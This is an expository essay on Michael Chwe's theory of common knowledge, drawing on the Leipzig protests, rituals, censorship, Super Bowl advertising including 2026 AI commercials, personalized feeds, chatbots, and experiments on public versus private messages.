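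According to Chwe, attendance stayed below 1,000 for many years and then reached as many as 325,000 in October 1989. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* puts the crowd on September 4 at about 1,200. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 2, 1989* reports that up to 20,000 people marched that day and faced police who had helmets, shields, batons and dogs. Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) puts the peak at more than 300,000 people on November 6, later than Chwe does. The Berlin Wall fell a few days afterward.

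Rouchier objects that people who want to know what others think can simply ask them. The Leipzig example partly answers this objection. Friends did ask one another, but strangers had good reason not to in a country where people could lose their jobs or worse for an opinion. The Monday crowd showed them what others thought, which they couldn't safely find out in conversation.

Leipzig had had a regular time and place to gather for seven years before the crowds grew, so these can't explain why they grew when they did. In the summer of 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through neighboring countries, which prompted more of those who stayed to protest. Protesting also became less risky. On October 17 the party press carried its first report of a demonstration, a few lines saying that tens of thousands had gathered in Leipzig and that both sides had shown restraint. Berliner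 Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) describes this as the point after which demonstrating no longer threatened people's existence, and attendance then rose sharply from week to week. People knew from the Monday habit when and where to gather while the protests were small and dangerous, and the largest crowds came after the government itself had published news of the protests.

Susanne Lohmann had offered another explanation in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), which covers forty-two Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. In an *informational cascade*, people act on what they infer from others' actions, and still others then draw inferences from what they do. Lohmann argued that the demonstrations revealed how bad the regime was, and that they faded once they had little left to reveal. In her account, citizens learn about the government from the crowd, whereas in Chwe's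 they learn about their fellow citizens. Both accounts predict that protests will snowball, but they differ about what would happen if each citizen privately received an accurate count of last Monday's crowd. The count could be enough for a cascade in Lohmann's account, but in Chwe's, citizens would also need to know that the others had received it.

In her 1997 essay, Lohmann also disputes a claim by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two co-authors that people join protests because they overestimate how much their own participation matters. In her model, people who judge this correctly may still protest. Each compares the cost of protesting with the chance that her own participation will decide the outcome. Suppose that ten people would each gain 1 from a change of regime, that at least three of them must protest to bring it about, and that each has a private cost of protesting somewhere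 between 0 and 1. In one stable outcome, nobody protests. In another, everyone with a cost below about 0.28 protests, because there is also a chance of about 0.28 that exactly two of the other nine will protest, which would make one more person decisive. Expectations matter in this model too, but a protester who is sure that enough others are coming has no reason to go, whereas Chwe's protesters become more willing as the crowd grows. Chwe's assumption fits a march of 300,000 better, since hardly anyone in it could expect to be decisive. Lohmann acknowledges that huge turnouts are a challenge for models like hers.

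Personal ties mattered beyond Leipzig. The economists Johannes Buggle, Max Deter and Martin Lange traced where more than 1,600 Protestant pastors had studied and worked, and compared their connections with weekly records of protests in 645 East German cities. Berliner Zeitung reports that a pastor's connection to another city raised the chance of a protest in the following week by 4.9 percentage points, an increase of more than 60 percent. Because rebellious pastors might have chosen rebellious cities, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the pastors' first jobs, which church authorities usually assigned. They estimated that without these networks there would have been 380 protests over ten weeks instead of 566. This is good evidence that trusted contacts spread the protests. But the contacts linked distant cities and mainly had to carry news, so the study provides little evidence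 about whether people in the same crowd needed common knowledge.

### Meaning, emotion and arousal

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought ceremonies get their power from what they mean. He compared royal tours in three societies. In sixteenth-century England, Elizabeth I rode past townsmen dressed as virtues. In fourteenth-century Java, King Hayam Wuruk traveled at the center of a procession, with a princess for each point of the compass. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Moroccan kings, whose society held that people truly own only what they can defend, kept moving to punish opponents and help allies. Each tour enacted its society's beliefs about power, and Geertz likened the traveling king to a wolf or tiger spreading its scent through its territory.

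Chwe replies that this explains how the three progresses differ but not why all three monarchs went on one. On Geertz's account, a progress should impress an onlooker just as much if she watches it alone. Chwe also thinks the wolf is a poor comparison, because another animal smells only the scent in front of it, while a villager knows that the procession has passed through other villages. And if ceremonies get their force from a society's existing beliefs, it is hard to see how the French revolutionaries could use them to establish new ones.

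Rouchier thinks Chwe goes too far the other way and neglects the symbols of unity a society already has. People can understand and repeat only some of what they see, and their history determines which parts. Chwe concedes that Elizabeth's subjects and Hayam Wuruk's would not have understood each other's progresses. Researchers could test how much each factor contributes by showing the same ceremony to people who can see the rest of the audience and to people who can't, and then swapping the familiar symbols for foreign ones.

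Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, emphasized emotion instead. He thought that assembling for a ritual produces *collective effervescence*, an intense shared excitement that binds people together. Chwe answers that some rituals work without an assembly. Families celebrate the Passover seder in separate homes, and someone singing the national anthem alone on a holiday can feel united with others just from knowing that they are singing too. Crowds also don't always share a mood. When students blocked a road in a spontaneous protest against the Vietnam War, about 250 of them stood around arguing over whether the barricade was worth the risk of arrest.

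Physical togetherness may still add something, even though these examples show that people can do without it. *Ringing the First Bell* (Heady, 2015) describes a ceremony that seems to involve both processes. On the first day of the Russian school year, the pupils of a village school stood around a square facing inward, while older pupils recited the school's rules to the six-year-olds in rhyming couplets. Each child could see the others receiving the same message, which gave them a shared experience to rely on in later dealings. Heady also credits the crowd, the music and the verse with making the children more receptive.

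Other researchers give a physical explanation. Eugene d'Aquili and Charles Laughlin argued in 1979 that rhythm and repetition arouse everyone in a group in a similar way, which makes it easier for them to act together. Chwe objects that if arousal were the only explanation, people could be aroused one at a time and would not need a collective ritual.

Later experiments weaken that reply by suggesting that moving together has effects of its own. *Seeking a Rapprochement Between Anthropology and the Cognitive Sciences* (Whitehouse and Cohen, 2012) reviews several of them. People who had walked in step cooperated more afterward than people who had just walked together, and pairs who had tapped their fingers in time liked each other more than pairs who hadn't. Four-year-olds who had made music together were more likely to help each other without being asked. Rowers could bear more pain after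 rowing in a synchronized group than after rowing alone, which suggests that their bodies had released more endorphins, natural painkillers that also improve mood. Researchers have also proposed that synchrony works by blurring the line between oneself and others, or by strengthening the sense of pursuing a shared goal.

Common knowledge could explain some of these results, since people who march in step can tell that the others are paying attention. It explains the results with children less well, because helping a partner isn't a coordination problem. A child can help whatever anyone else does.

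Whitehouse and Cohen also report a survey of 644 rituals from 74 language groups. The rarest rituals tended to be the most painful or frightening, while frequent ones were mostly calm, and groups with frequent, calm rituals tended to be much larger. Chwe would expect frequent repetition in large groups, since it lets strangers assume that they know the same things. His theory has no obvious role for pain, which Whitehouse and Cohen think bonds small groups tightly. They caution that the survey shows only correlations.

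An experiment could separate bonding from common knowledge by varying synchrony and visibility independently. Some participants would move in time behind screens, and others would move out of time in full view of one another. Everyone would then hear an invitation to do something together, with the screens still in place. Afterward they would play a coordination game and a game with a free-rider problem. If synchrony bonds people, it should make them more generous in both games, even behind the screens. If the effect comes from common knowledge, seeing the others should help, but only in the coordination game.

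### Fights over publicity

A government that gathers a crowd can't be sure what the crowd will do. Public executions were supposed to terrify spectators, but the philosopher Michel Foucault described how crowds that thought a sentence unjust sometimes rioted and even snatched the condemned man from the executioner. People in these crowds saw how many others objected to the state's power.

Jeremy Bentham's *panopticon*, an eighteenth-century prison design, puts the cells in a circle around a guard tower so that a few guards can watch everyone. The layout has a weakness, because every prisoner can also watch the tower. If the guard fell asleep in plain sight, all the prisoners would see it and know that the others could too. Bentham's design hid the guards behind blinds and smoked glass. This is usually explained as a way to keep each prisoner guessing whether anyone is watching him, but Chwe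 argues that it also denies the prisoners a common signal. Stateville prison in Illinois had an open tower, and every prisoner could see when the tower guard's back was turned, so the warden from 1936 to 1961 posted extra guards elsewhere.

Other authorities have tried to stop people from gathering. Slaveholders in the American South forbade five or more enslaved people to meet without a white observer, and enslaved people met secretly in places they called hush arbors. The political scientist James Scott observed that a landowner whose tenants are angry about higher rents would rather see them one at a time, and perhaps make concessions, than face them together in public. Separate meetings keep the tenants from watching one another complain.

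Chwe concludes that censors crack down hardest on public communication, such as mass meetings, flags and graffiti. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested a related idea in China in 2013. They collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. The censors concentrated on posts about events that had brought people together or might, even when the posts supported the government. Posts that harshly criticized the state and its leaders were no more likely to disappear than others. In 2014 the three researchers reported similar results from an experiment in which they submitted their own posts.

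This fits the view that governments fear joint action more than discontent. It fits Chwe's theory less well, because criticism that stays online also shows each reader that others are unhappy and that many people can see the criticism. The censors behaved as if they could tolerate shared grievances as long as people had no event to rally around.

In 2019, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky challenged the finding about criticism. They argued that many of the surviving critical posts were responses to government requests for public comment, and that censors were more likely to remove unsolicited criticism. If so, Chinese censors do worry about open grievances, except when officials have invited them.

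## Broadcasts, advertising and divided audiences

Television viewers can usually work out who else is watching, even though they can't see each other. When a program airs at eight o'clock on Thursdays, each viewer knows from the schedule when the others are watching. She also has a rough idea of how many there are, because newspapers publish audience figures and colleagues discuss the program the next morning. She knows, too, that the broadcaster sends the same pictures to every set. If she sees a company announce a new product at 8:15, she can assume that millions of other people have just seen it and can assume that she has too.

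If the company instead phoned ten thousand households and played each the same recording, everyone who picked up would get the message, but nobody would know whether the company had called ten thousand others or ten. The company could say in the recording that the whole town was getting the same call, but a listener would have to believe this, and also believe that her neighbors had picked up, listened to the end and believed it too. A commercial on a local station with ten thousand viewers avoids most of these doubts.

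A broadcast loses some of this advantage when viewers can't be sure of the schedule, the audience or the content. People who stream a program a week late no longer know when the others saw it. Stations also insert local commercials into national programs. *Most Streamed Super Bowl Ever*, by the ad-tracking company AdImpact, lists several that ran during the 2026 Super Bowl. Viewers in Boston saw one for Citizens Bank, and viewers in Seattle saw one for Les Schwab Tires. A viewer in Boston would have been wrong to assume that the whole country had just seen the bank's commercial.

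### Ceremonies and disasters on live television

The media scholars Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz studied the broadcasts that come closest to making a whole country one audience. In 1992 they defined *media events* as public ceremonies that television carries live and treats as historic. One of their models was Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem, when he offered Israel peace in exchange for the territory it had captured in 1967. They called such journeys "conquests." Their other categories were "contests," such as the World Cup and presidential debates, and "coronations," which include royal weddings and state funerals.

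Katz and Liebes (2007), in *‘No More Peace!’*, list what these broadcasts have in common. Organizers plan them in advance, channels drop their normal programs to show them live to an enormous audience, and narrators speak of them with reverence. People feel that they ought to watch. The event usually draws a society together, often by reconciling opponents. The dropped programs and the sense of obligation probably contribute most to common knowledge. Someone who finds the same funeral on every channel can tell that her neighbors are watching and can guess that they expect her to be watching too.

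By 2007 Katz and his co-author, Tamar Liebes, thought that disasters, terrorism and war were displacing ceremonies on live television. Channels had multiplied and were competing too fiercely to join national celebrations. Viewers had also seen too many historic moments turn out badly. The couple married in the 1981 royal wedding divorced, and assassins killed both Sadat and Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister who made peace with Jordan. Meanwhile, lighter equipment let crews broadcast from the scene of an attack for hours or days, in what Liebes called *disaster marathons*.

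Disasters are unscheduled, but continuous coverage partly makes up for this because people can tune in at any time and still know what everyone else is watching. Governments lose more than viewers do when broadcasts shift from ceremonies to disasters. Officials can largely choose what becomes common knowledge when they stage a ceremony with broadcasters, but a disaster may make it common knowledge that they were unprepared.

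Katz and Liebes offered this mainly as an impression. They didn't count broadcasts over time, and they weren't sure that disasters had become more frequent. Research by Liebes and a colleague in Israel suggests a limit to the trend. As attacks became routine during the second Palestinian uprising, broadcasters gave them less marathon coverage.

### Products that people buy because others do

Chwe looked for evidence of common knowledge in advertising, where companies decide how much publicity is worth. Buying something can be a coordination problem. A fax machine is useless unless other people own one, a film is more fun if friends have seen it, and a host may want to serve a beer that his guests know. Chwe calls such products *social goods*. Their makers need each buyer to see the advertisement and know that others have seen it.

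The makers of Listerine faced this problem in the 1920s with bad breath, which people were too polite to discuss. They had sold Listerine as a surgical antiseptic and now wanted people to rinse their mouths with it, which most would have found disgusting. So they revived "halitosis," an obscure medical term for bad breath, and ran advertisements with headlines such as "If your friends were entirely frank with you." At the campaign's height, the magazines and newspapers that carried it had a combined readership of 110 million a month, and profits rose fortyfold in seven years. Chwe reasons that the medical term let readers see themselves as part of a large group with the same complaint, while the size of the campaign let them assume that others were trying Listerine. But the advertisements may also have worked by frightening each reader separately, which wouldn't require readers to know anything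 about each other.

Advertisers can also give people false beliefs about one another. When a theater in Bridgeport was about to open with two new plays, the publicist Harry Reichenbach placed a half-page advertisement in the local newspaper for a client who competed with it. In the advertisement, the client thanked the few people who had asked him to revive the two plays, but said he would not because half the town already knew the cues. Nobody in town had seen either play, but each reader could now think that everyone else had.

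### What 119 brands paid

To test his idea with numbers, Chwe examined 119 brands that advertised on the three main US networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, in October 1988 and in February and July 1989. He classed 18 of them as social. Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, supplied estimates of each program's audience and the price of its commercials. Chwe used these to calculate the average audience for each brand's commercials and what the brand paid to show one commercial to a thousand households.

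| | Brands | Average audience (millions of households) | Cost per thousand households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 13 | 7.3 | $10.50 |
| Computers | 2 | 5.4 | $9.50 |
| U.S. Army | 1 | 5.9 | $10.10 |
| Domino's Pizza | 1 | 9.5 | $9.10 |
| Gallo wine | 1 | 7.9 | $9.10 |
| **All social brands** | **18** | **7.1** | **$10.20** |
| Cameras and film | 2 | 6.9 | $10.70 |
| Shaving products | 2 | 7.8 | $9.70 |
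| Breakfast cereal | 27 | 6.0 | $6.30 |
| Household cleaners | 14 | 5.3 | $3.90 |
| **All other brands** (including types not listed) | **101** | **5.6** | **$5.40** |

The social brands advertised on more popular programs and paid almost twice as much per household. This was partly because advertisers paid more to reach certain viewers, such as those in households with incomes above $60,000. Allowing only for the time of year, Chwe found that social brands paid $4.29 more per thousand households. When he also allowed for the audience's age, sex, income and region, and for the share of households that saw the campaign at least once in four weeks, the difference fell to $1.17, or around 20 percent. These factors thus accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gap.

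Popular programs also cost advertisers more per household in general. After similar adjustments, an audience larger by 2.6 million households was associated with a price per household 10 to 15 percent higher. Viewers may remember commercials on popular programs better or take an expensive slot as a sign of quality, and networks may be able to negotiate higher prices for their few hits. Chwe replies that these reasons apply to detergent as much as to beer, so they don't explain why the makers of social goods in particular buy the expensive slots. Those companies also didn't pay more simply because they advertised more, since many makers of other products spent similar amounts in total but paid much less per household.

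Chwe's list of social brands is the weak point, since 13 of the 18 were beers. He acknowledges that his finding may be about beer drinkers rather than social goods. The other five social brands paid about $9.50 on average, so the raw gap doesn't come from beer alone. But camera and shaving brands, which he classed as nonsocial, paid just as much. Computers fit his account worst. Their buyers had the clearest reason to care what other people bought, but computer commercials ran on programs with slightly smaller audiences than those the average nonsocial brand used.

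The audiences may also have been too small to create much common knowledge. The United States had 90.4 million households at the time, so the average social brand's commercial reached about 8 percent of them and the average nonsocial brand's about 6 percent. Someone who saw a beer commercial had little reason to assume her guests had also seen it that night. She might be more confident if the commercial ran every week or if her friends watched the same programs, but Chwe had no data on what viewers believed about one another.

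Other research he cites suggests that people choose differently when others can see their choice. The sociologist Juliet Schor found that women were more likely to buy expensive brands of lipstick, which they use in public, than expensive brands of facial cleanser, which they use at home. This supports his distinction between public and private products, but it isn't clear that the women were coordinating. A woman who buys an expensive lipstick to show others that she can afford it may prefer that nobody else buys it.

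### Viewers who are hard to reach

Economists have since explained the high price of large audiences without reference to what viewers know about one another. In the simplest version of Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues' model, in *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets* (2024), an advertiser wants to reach each person once. Suppose a hundred people watch a popular program, and fifty of them also watch a less popular one that nobody else watches. An advertiser that has already bought time on the popular program gains nothing by adding the other. If it buys time only on the less popular program, it misses fifty people whom it can't reach any other way. The popular program's owner can therefore charge for half of its viewers, while the other owner can't charge for any.

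In data on American television from 2015, the model explained 34 to 35 percent of the variation in price per viewer among the companies that own networks. It also offers a reason advertisers pay extra for young men, who watch the least television and so are the hardest to reach elsewhere. Gentzkow and colleagues caution that none of their evidence is a pure test, because they couldn't change competition among networks while holding everything else constant.

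Their model makes the premium for large audiences much weaker evidence of common knowledge. But it assumes that all advertisers value audiences in the same way, so it can't explain why beer companies paid more than makers of bleach. Chwe had also considered whether popular programs cost more because they reach people who rarely watch television. He found that social brands paid more even when their campaigns reached the same share of households. His remaining evidence is the 20 percent difference, which depends heavily on beer.

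Even that difference may not require a public broadcast. Pastine and Pastine (2002), in *Consumption Externalities, Coordination, and Advertising*, agree with Chwe that advertising can coordinate what buyers expect of one another. *Advertising and Coordination in Markets with Consumption Scale Effects* shows that advertising could do so even if nobody can observe how much a company advertises. In this model, people who haven't seen an advertisement for a product conclude that it is probably not worth much to them, and companies advertise to prevent that conclusion. Buyers could make the same inference if companies advertised by phone. Researchers have since run a more direct test with radio and loudspeakers, giving some people a message publicly and others the same message privately.

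### The Super Bowl

Audience size is much less of a problem for Chwe's account when the program is the Super Bowl. Nielsen (2026) reports that 43.5 percent of households with television had the game on in January 1989, during the period Chwe's data cover. The figure for 2026 was 39.7 percent, with 125.6 million viewers, slightly below the record of 127.7 million in 2025. Nielsen has changed its methods and now counts people who watch away from home, so the totals aren't strictly comparable. But someone who sees a commercial during the game can assume that about four homes in ten are watching.

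Chwe counted the products that companies advertised during the Super Bowl from 1989 to 2000. Beer, soft drinks and cars accounted for 227 of the 550 commercials. Cereals, which made up 27 of the 119 brands in his network study, accounted for two. Some other advertisers sold almost pure coordination goods. Shoppers want a credit card only if stores accept it, and stores accept it only if shoppers carry it. The Discover card ran six commercials during the 1986 game. The job site Monster.com needed employers and job seekers to expect to find each other on its site. It also bought time during a much-publicized interview with Monica Lewinsky, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to reach football fans.

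Gentzkow and his co-authors would instead explain both purchases by the programs' ability to attract people who seldom watch television. One of the four, Ali Yurukoglu, calls the Super Bowl's viewers "scarce eyeballs" in *Why advertisers pay more to reach viewers who watch less*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement cost $7 million in 2024.

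The journalist Tim Noah argued in Slate that this kind of spending was a waste. He calculated that a company could reach up to 60 percent more adults under 50 by buying time on a combination of other programs. Nyhan (2005) replied that Noah had overlooked Chwe's point, because the viewers of those other programs wouldn't know about one another. If Noah counted each person only once, his figure is also a problem for the scarcity explanation, since advertisers were paying more to reach fewer people. They must have been paying for something else, which could have been common knowledge but could also have been the press coverage that Super Bowl commercials attract.

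OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran its first television commercial during the 2025 Super Bowl, according to Axios' *AI, super drugs and smart glasses* (2026). AdImpact counted five AI-related commercials that year and twelve in 2026. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026) reports 15 out of 66 for 2026, but its count also includes commercials made with AI. Carmakers ran three commercials in 2026. Beer companies also ran three, down from nine in 2023. In the twelve years Chwe studied, the average was about six for cars and seven for beer.

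This change doesn't fit his theory very well. A chatbot is less of a social good than a beer or a credit card, because most people use it alone and it works just as well if their friends have never heard of it. Chatbot makers do benefit if people feel less foolish trying one when they think others are too. But they could also have bought the airtime simply to reach many potential customers at once. *Google Vs. Amazon Vs. OpenAI Vs. Anthropic* (Katje, 2026) puts the price at $8 million to $10 million for 30 seconds.

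Anthropic's commercial had the clearest effect. It promoted the company's chatbot, Claude, by mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In it, a man asks for help with his stomach muscles and gets a sales pitch (Fortune, 2026). EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* reports that Claude's daily users rose by 11 percent after the game, compared with 2.7 percent for ChatGPT. According to Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (2026), downloads of Claude in the week of the game were 211 percent higher than in mid-January, while those of its main competitors were flat or down. The commercial may not explain all of this growth, because ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT* notes that Anthropic had also released a new model at about the same time. The growth also doesn't show that common knowledge mattered, since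 a viewer who dislikes advertisements could have downloaded Claude without knowing that anyone else had seen the commercial.

Amazon's commercial showed the actor Chris Hemsworth imagining ways that Amazon's voice assistant might kill him. The joke depends on viewers recognizing a fear of AI, and each viewer could tell that Amazon expected the whole country to recognize it. This may have made the fear slightly more public. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to ask viewers what they thought other viewers believed. Marketing Brew reports that nearly half of the online mentions of the AI commercials were negative, but these commercials drew only 6 percent of all mentions of the game's advertising. The commercial also didn't suggest anything that worried viewers could do together.

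### Fewer shared programs

Occasions like the Super Bowl are now rare. The shared audience began to shrink before streaming. Chwe quotes an estimate that the 1990s comedy *Seinfeld* drew only a third of the audience share of the biggest hits of the 1960s. In August 2026, streaming took up 49.6 percent of the time Americans spent watching television, and YouTube alone took up a record 15.8 percent (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*). The shares for May were 20.4 percent for cable and 19.2 percent for broadcast networks (PPC Land, 2026). Nielsen is changing how it makes these estimates, so they may shift.

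Live sport is the main exception. Sports Video Group's *Nielsen's The Gauge* (2025) reports that the broadcast networks' share in October 2025 averaged 22.0 percent from Monday to Saturday and 27.3 percent on Sundays, when most professional football games take place. The three most popular programs that month were football games with more than 20 million viewers each (informitv, 2025), but that is only about 6 percent of Americans. An announcement during one of these games would be public among the fans watching, but a viewer couldn't assume that a particular colleague or neighbor had seen it.

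People can still learn about one another when they stream. Many can watch the same series in the same month and talk about it, and AdImpact estimates that most of the 2026 Super Bowl's audience streamed the game. Learning about one another is harder when a company chooses different material for each person.

### Personalized feeds

In 1995 David Weinberger, who headed a web marketing company, warned that newspapers would lose one of their main strengths if software picked the stories for each reader. Readers would no longer learn from the paper what everyone else in their community was supposed to know. Social media feeds now work in much the same way, so their users lose this knowledge too.

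Nadia and Omar live in the same large apartment building. Each would complain to the landlord if the other were at least 50 percent likely to complain too, and each expects anyone who learns of the landlord's latest misdeed to complain. Nadia sees a story about it in her feed. Before she saw it, she would have thought the site equally likely to be showing the story to 60 percent of the residents or to only 5 percent.

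If the site picks residents at random, Nadia was twelve times as likely to see the story in the first case as in the second. Having seen it, she can be about 92 percent sure that most residents have too. Omar is then about 56 percent likely to have seen it, so she complains. But if she knows that the site shows her every story about housing, she would have seen this one in either case, and she learns nothing about anyone else from seeing it. Omar is then only about one-third likely to have seen it, so she keeps quiet, even if he and most other residents are reading it at that moment.

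Both versions of the feed can reach the same people, but with the personalized one, Nadia no longer has reason to think that others probably saw what she saw. People who don't realize that their feeds are personalized may still assume this and overestimate how much they share with others, like the participants in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues who treated private knowledge as common.

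A view counter restores some of the missing information. Everyone who opens a video sees the number and knows that other viewers can see it too. But the number usually covers the whole site, so Nadia learns very little about Omar from two million views. Later viewers also learn more than earlier ones. Someone who arrives after a million views knows about the people who came before, but the first thousand viewers saw a small number and may never return to check it. The late viewer is like Dan on the bus, who could see Ruth when she had her back to him and couldn't count on him.

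A list of trending topics works like a newspaper's front page if the site shows everyone the same list. If the site tailors the list to each user, users don't know whether others have seen the same topics, as with the feed. Sharing a story in a group chat does more to create common knowledge, because members know who belongs to the group and can see who has replied. A chat among all the residents of Nadia's building could make the story public there with only a few dozen views, though people in other buildings would learn nothing from it.

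In *Elevating Common Knowledge*, Chwe (2015) is more optimistic about social media, calling the platforms "prime common knowledge generators." He argues that they make it much easier for someone thinking of joining a march to know that others have heard about it. This is plausible for an event page that lists who is coming, but the survey he mentions can't show it. He and his co-authors questioned 876 people who took part in the immigration marches in Los Angeles on May 1, 2006, and only 19 percent had found out about them through the internet. Twitter launched and Facebook opened to the public only that year.

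### Answers that nobody else sees

A chatbot's answer is more private than a post in a feed. Two people who see the same post can refer to it later, but a chatbot writes its answer for one person, and nobody else sees it unless that person shares it. A million people could each learn from a chatbot that a company had hidden an accident, without knowing that the others had learned it too. The accident would then be mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, as the father's announcement would be in the muddy children puzzle if he made it to each child privately.

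Users might still assume that a chatbot gives everyone much the same answer, just as a dentist assumes that other dentists have learned what she learned. This assumption is a better guide to what others know about settled facts than about news. A user who asks about this morning's accident can't tell how many other people have asked, and a chatbot's answer may depend on the wording of the question.

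Advertisements inside a chatbot conversation are private in the same way. Anthropic used the most public advertising slot in the country to criticize these ads, which may be the most private kind. The contrast could test Chwe's theory better than the network data did, because companies can now choose whether to reach people together or one at a time. If he is right, detergent makers should be more willing than brewers to move their spending into chatbots, even when both want to reach the same customers.

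Private channels can sometimes solve a coordination problem without common knowledge. Chwe describes a reporting system called Callisto, which a nonprofit was developing in 2015 for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor who fears being the only accuser can upload her evidence, and the system forwards it to the authorities only if someone else uploads evidence about the same person. She doesn't have to know whether other survivors exist or what they are thinking. But the system is useful only if enough survivors have heard of it and trust it, so even a private channel like this needs some publicity to get started.

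## Experiments on public and private messages

Chwe's advertising data show what companies paid for an audience, but not what viewers believed about one another. An experimenter can study the effect of those beliefs more directly by giving two groups the same message and letting only one group know that others received it too. If common knowledge matters, the two groups should behave differently.

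### A game with a loudspeaker

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker turned this test into a market game. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Each participant played a butcher or a baker. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that she would get only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would make hot dogs only if their price was high enough.

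The baker always learned the price, and the researchers varied what else she knew. APS's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a report on a talk that Pinker gave in 2016, describes the versions roughly as follows:

- **Private knowledge:** A messenger tells the baker the price, and she has no reason to think the butcher knows it.
- **Shared knowledge, one layer:** The baker knows that the butcher has heard the price, but he doesn't know that she has.
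- **Shared knowledge, two layers:** The butcher also knows that the baker has heard the price, but he doesn't know that she knows he has.
- **Common knowledge:** A loudspeaker announces the price to everyone.

With private knowledge, about 10 percent of participants tried to work together according to Pinker, or about 15 percent according to Thomas in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). With shared knowledge, about half did. After the loudspeaker announcement, 90 percent did according to Pinker, or 85 percent according to Thomas.

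Thomas added that the private figure stayed at about 15 percent even when the researchers changed the payoffs or the number of people involved. This is a little surprising, because a large enough reward should tempt a baker to take a chance on the butcher, just as good enough odds would have tempted Ruth off the bus. Perhaps the payoffs didn't vary enough, or perhaps participants thought less about the odds than about whether the butcher would know.

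The bakers with shared knowledge took more risk than they should have. Suppose the payoffs are the same as on the bus, with 6 for working together, 4 for working alone and 0 for a failed attempt. With one layer, the butcher has only private knowledge. If butchers behave like bakers, he has about a 15 percent chance of making hot dogs, so making buns is worth only 0.9 on average. With two layers, the butcher is in the position of a baker with one layer, so he has about an even chance of making hot dogs, and buns are worth 3. Both are less than the 4 that rolls would bring. After the loudspeaker announcement, buns are worth at least 5.1.

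So about half the participants with shared knowledge acted as if they had something closer to common knowledge, an error that De Freitas and colleagues also found. The loudspeaker still made a large difference. Pinker gives one figure, just under half, for both kinds of shared knowledge, which suggests that an extra layer did little by itself. This fits the researchers' conclusion that people treat common knowledge as a separate category and don't count layers.

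In the game, however, the researchers told participants about the loudspeaker, so participants had no reason to wonder whether the butcher was listening. The experiments show what people do once they are sure that others have heard, but not whether a real loudspeaker would make them sure. Some participants may also have taken a public announcement as a hint that they were supposed to work together.

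Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker found a similar effect on embarrassment. They had people sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to judges on a video screen, who were actually a recording. All the singers believed that the judges could see them, but only some believed that the judges knew the singers could see the judges. APS reports that these singers were much more embarrassed than the others.

*You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012) reports another laboratory experiment. Participants played a *weak-link game*, in which each player's payoff depends on the lowest choice anyone makes. They played thirteen rounds in randomly drawn pairs and were advised to choose the option that would pay both players most. In one version, the advice appeared on everyone's screen, but this wasn't common knowledge. In others, players had either one more layer of knowledge about their partners or full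 common knowledge of the advice. The researchers predicted that common knowledge would work best, but players did better with just the one more layer.

The two games differ in ways that may explain this. Thomas and his colleagues gave participants a fact about the market and left them to work out how their partners would respond. Advice already points to an action, so making it public may add less. Players who face many partners in a row can also learn what people usually choose. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that more common knowledge always brings more coordination.

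### Listening alone and listening together

The political scientist Eric Arias ran an experiment that comes close to an ideal test of Chwe's idea outside the laboratory. It took place in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. In 2013 the town had no radio station, but a loudspeaker on top of the town hall occasionally carried advertisements for bricks or livestock. Arias used the loudspeaker for the experiment, which Kumar summarizes in *How Media Influence Social Norms*.

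Working with the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, and a local organization, Arias prepared an hour-long soap opera about a young husband who gradually turns from loving to violent. The script presented the rejection of violence as the town's own view, with lines to the effect that the people of Quialana believe beating women is wrong. Quialana is hilly, and its slopes keep the sound of the loudspeaker from reaching some homes. Arias also invited a random selection of households in each area to listen, which gave him four groups:

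| | Within reach of the loudspeaker | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Invited to listen** | Could hear the broadcast with others in a cafeteria beside the town hall | Got a CD to play at home |
| **Not invited** | Could hear the broadcast from home | Got nothing |

The staff who delivered the CDs tried to keep each household from suspecting that others had one. They called it a pilot, hinted that the household might be the only one to hear it, and kept their other materials out of sight. They delivered the CDs on a Saturday morning, before that evening's broadcast.

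Over the next few days, the team surveyed 340 people in 200 households. Listening to the CD had no detectable effect. People whose households had been invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than those with the CD to sign a petition for a support group for abused women. They were also 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbor beat his wife, and 16 points more likely to say they would teach their children that men and women are equally responsible for housework.

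They also thought their neighbors took violence against women more seriously, rating the town's concern higher by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. People who could hear the loudspeaker but were not invited also changed their views of the problem and of their neighbors, though there was weaker evidence that they would act differently. Kumar concludes that a public broadcast can be enough without a meeting. Only about one in four invited households came to the cafeteria, and some of the others listened from home.

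In one contrary result, people invited to the cafeteria were more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that the broadcast may have made it clearer how common the violence was, or that listeners expected men to react badly if more women spoke out. The soap opera also gave listeners no specific way to act against the violence.

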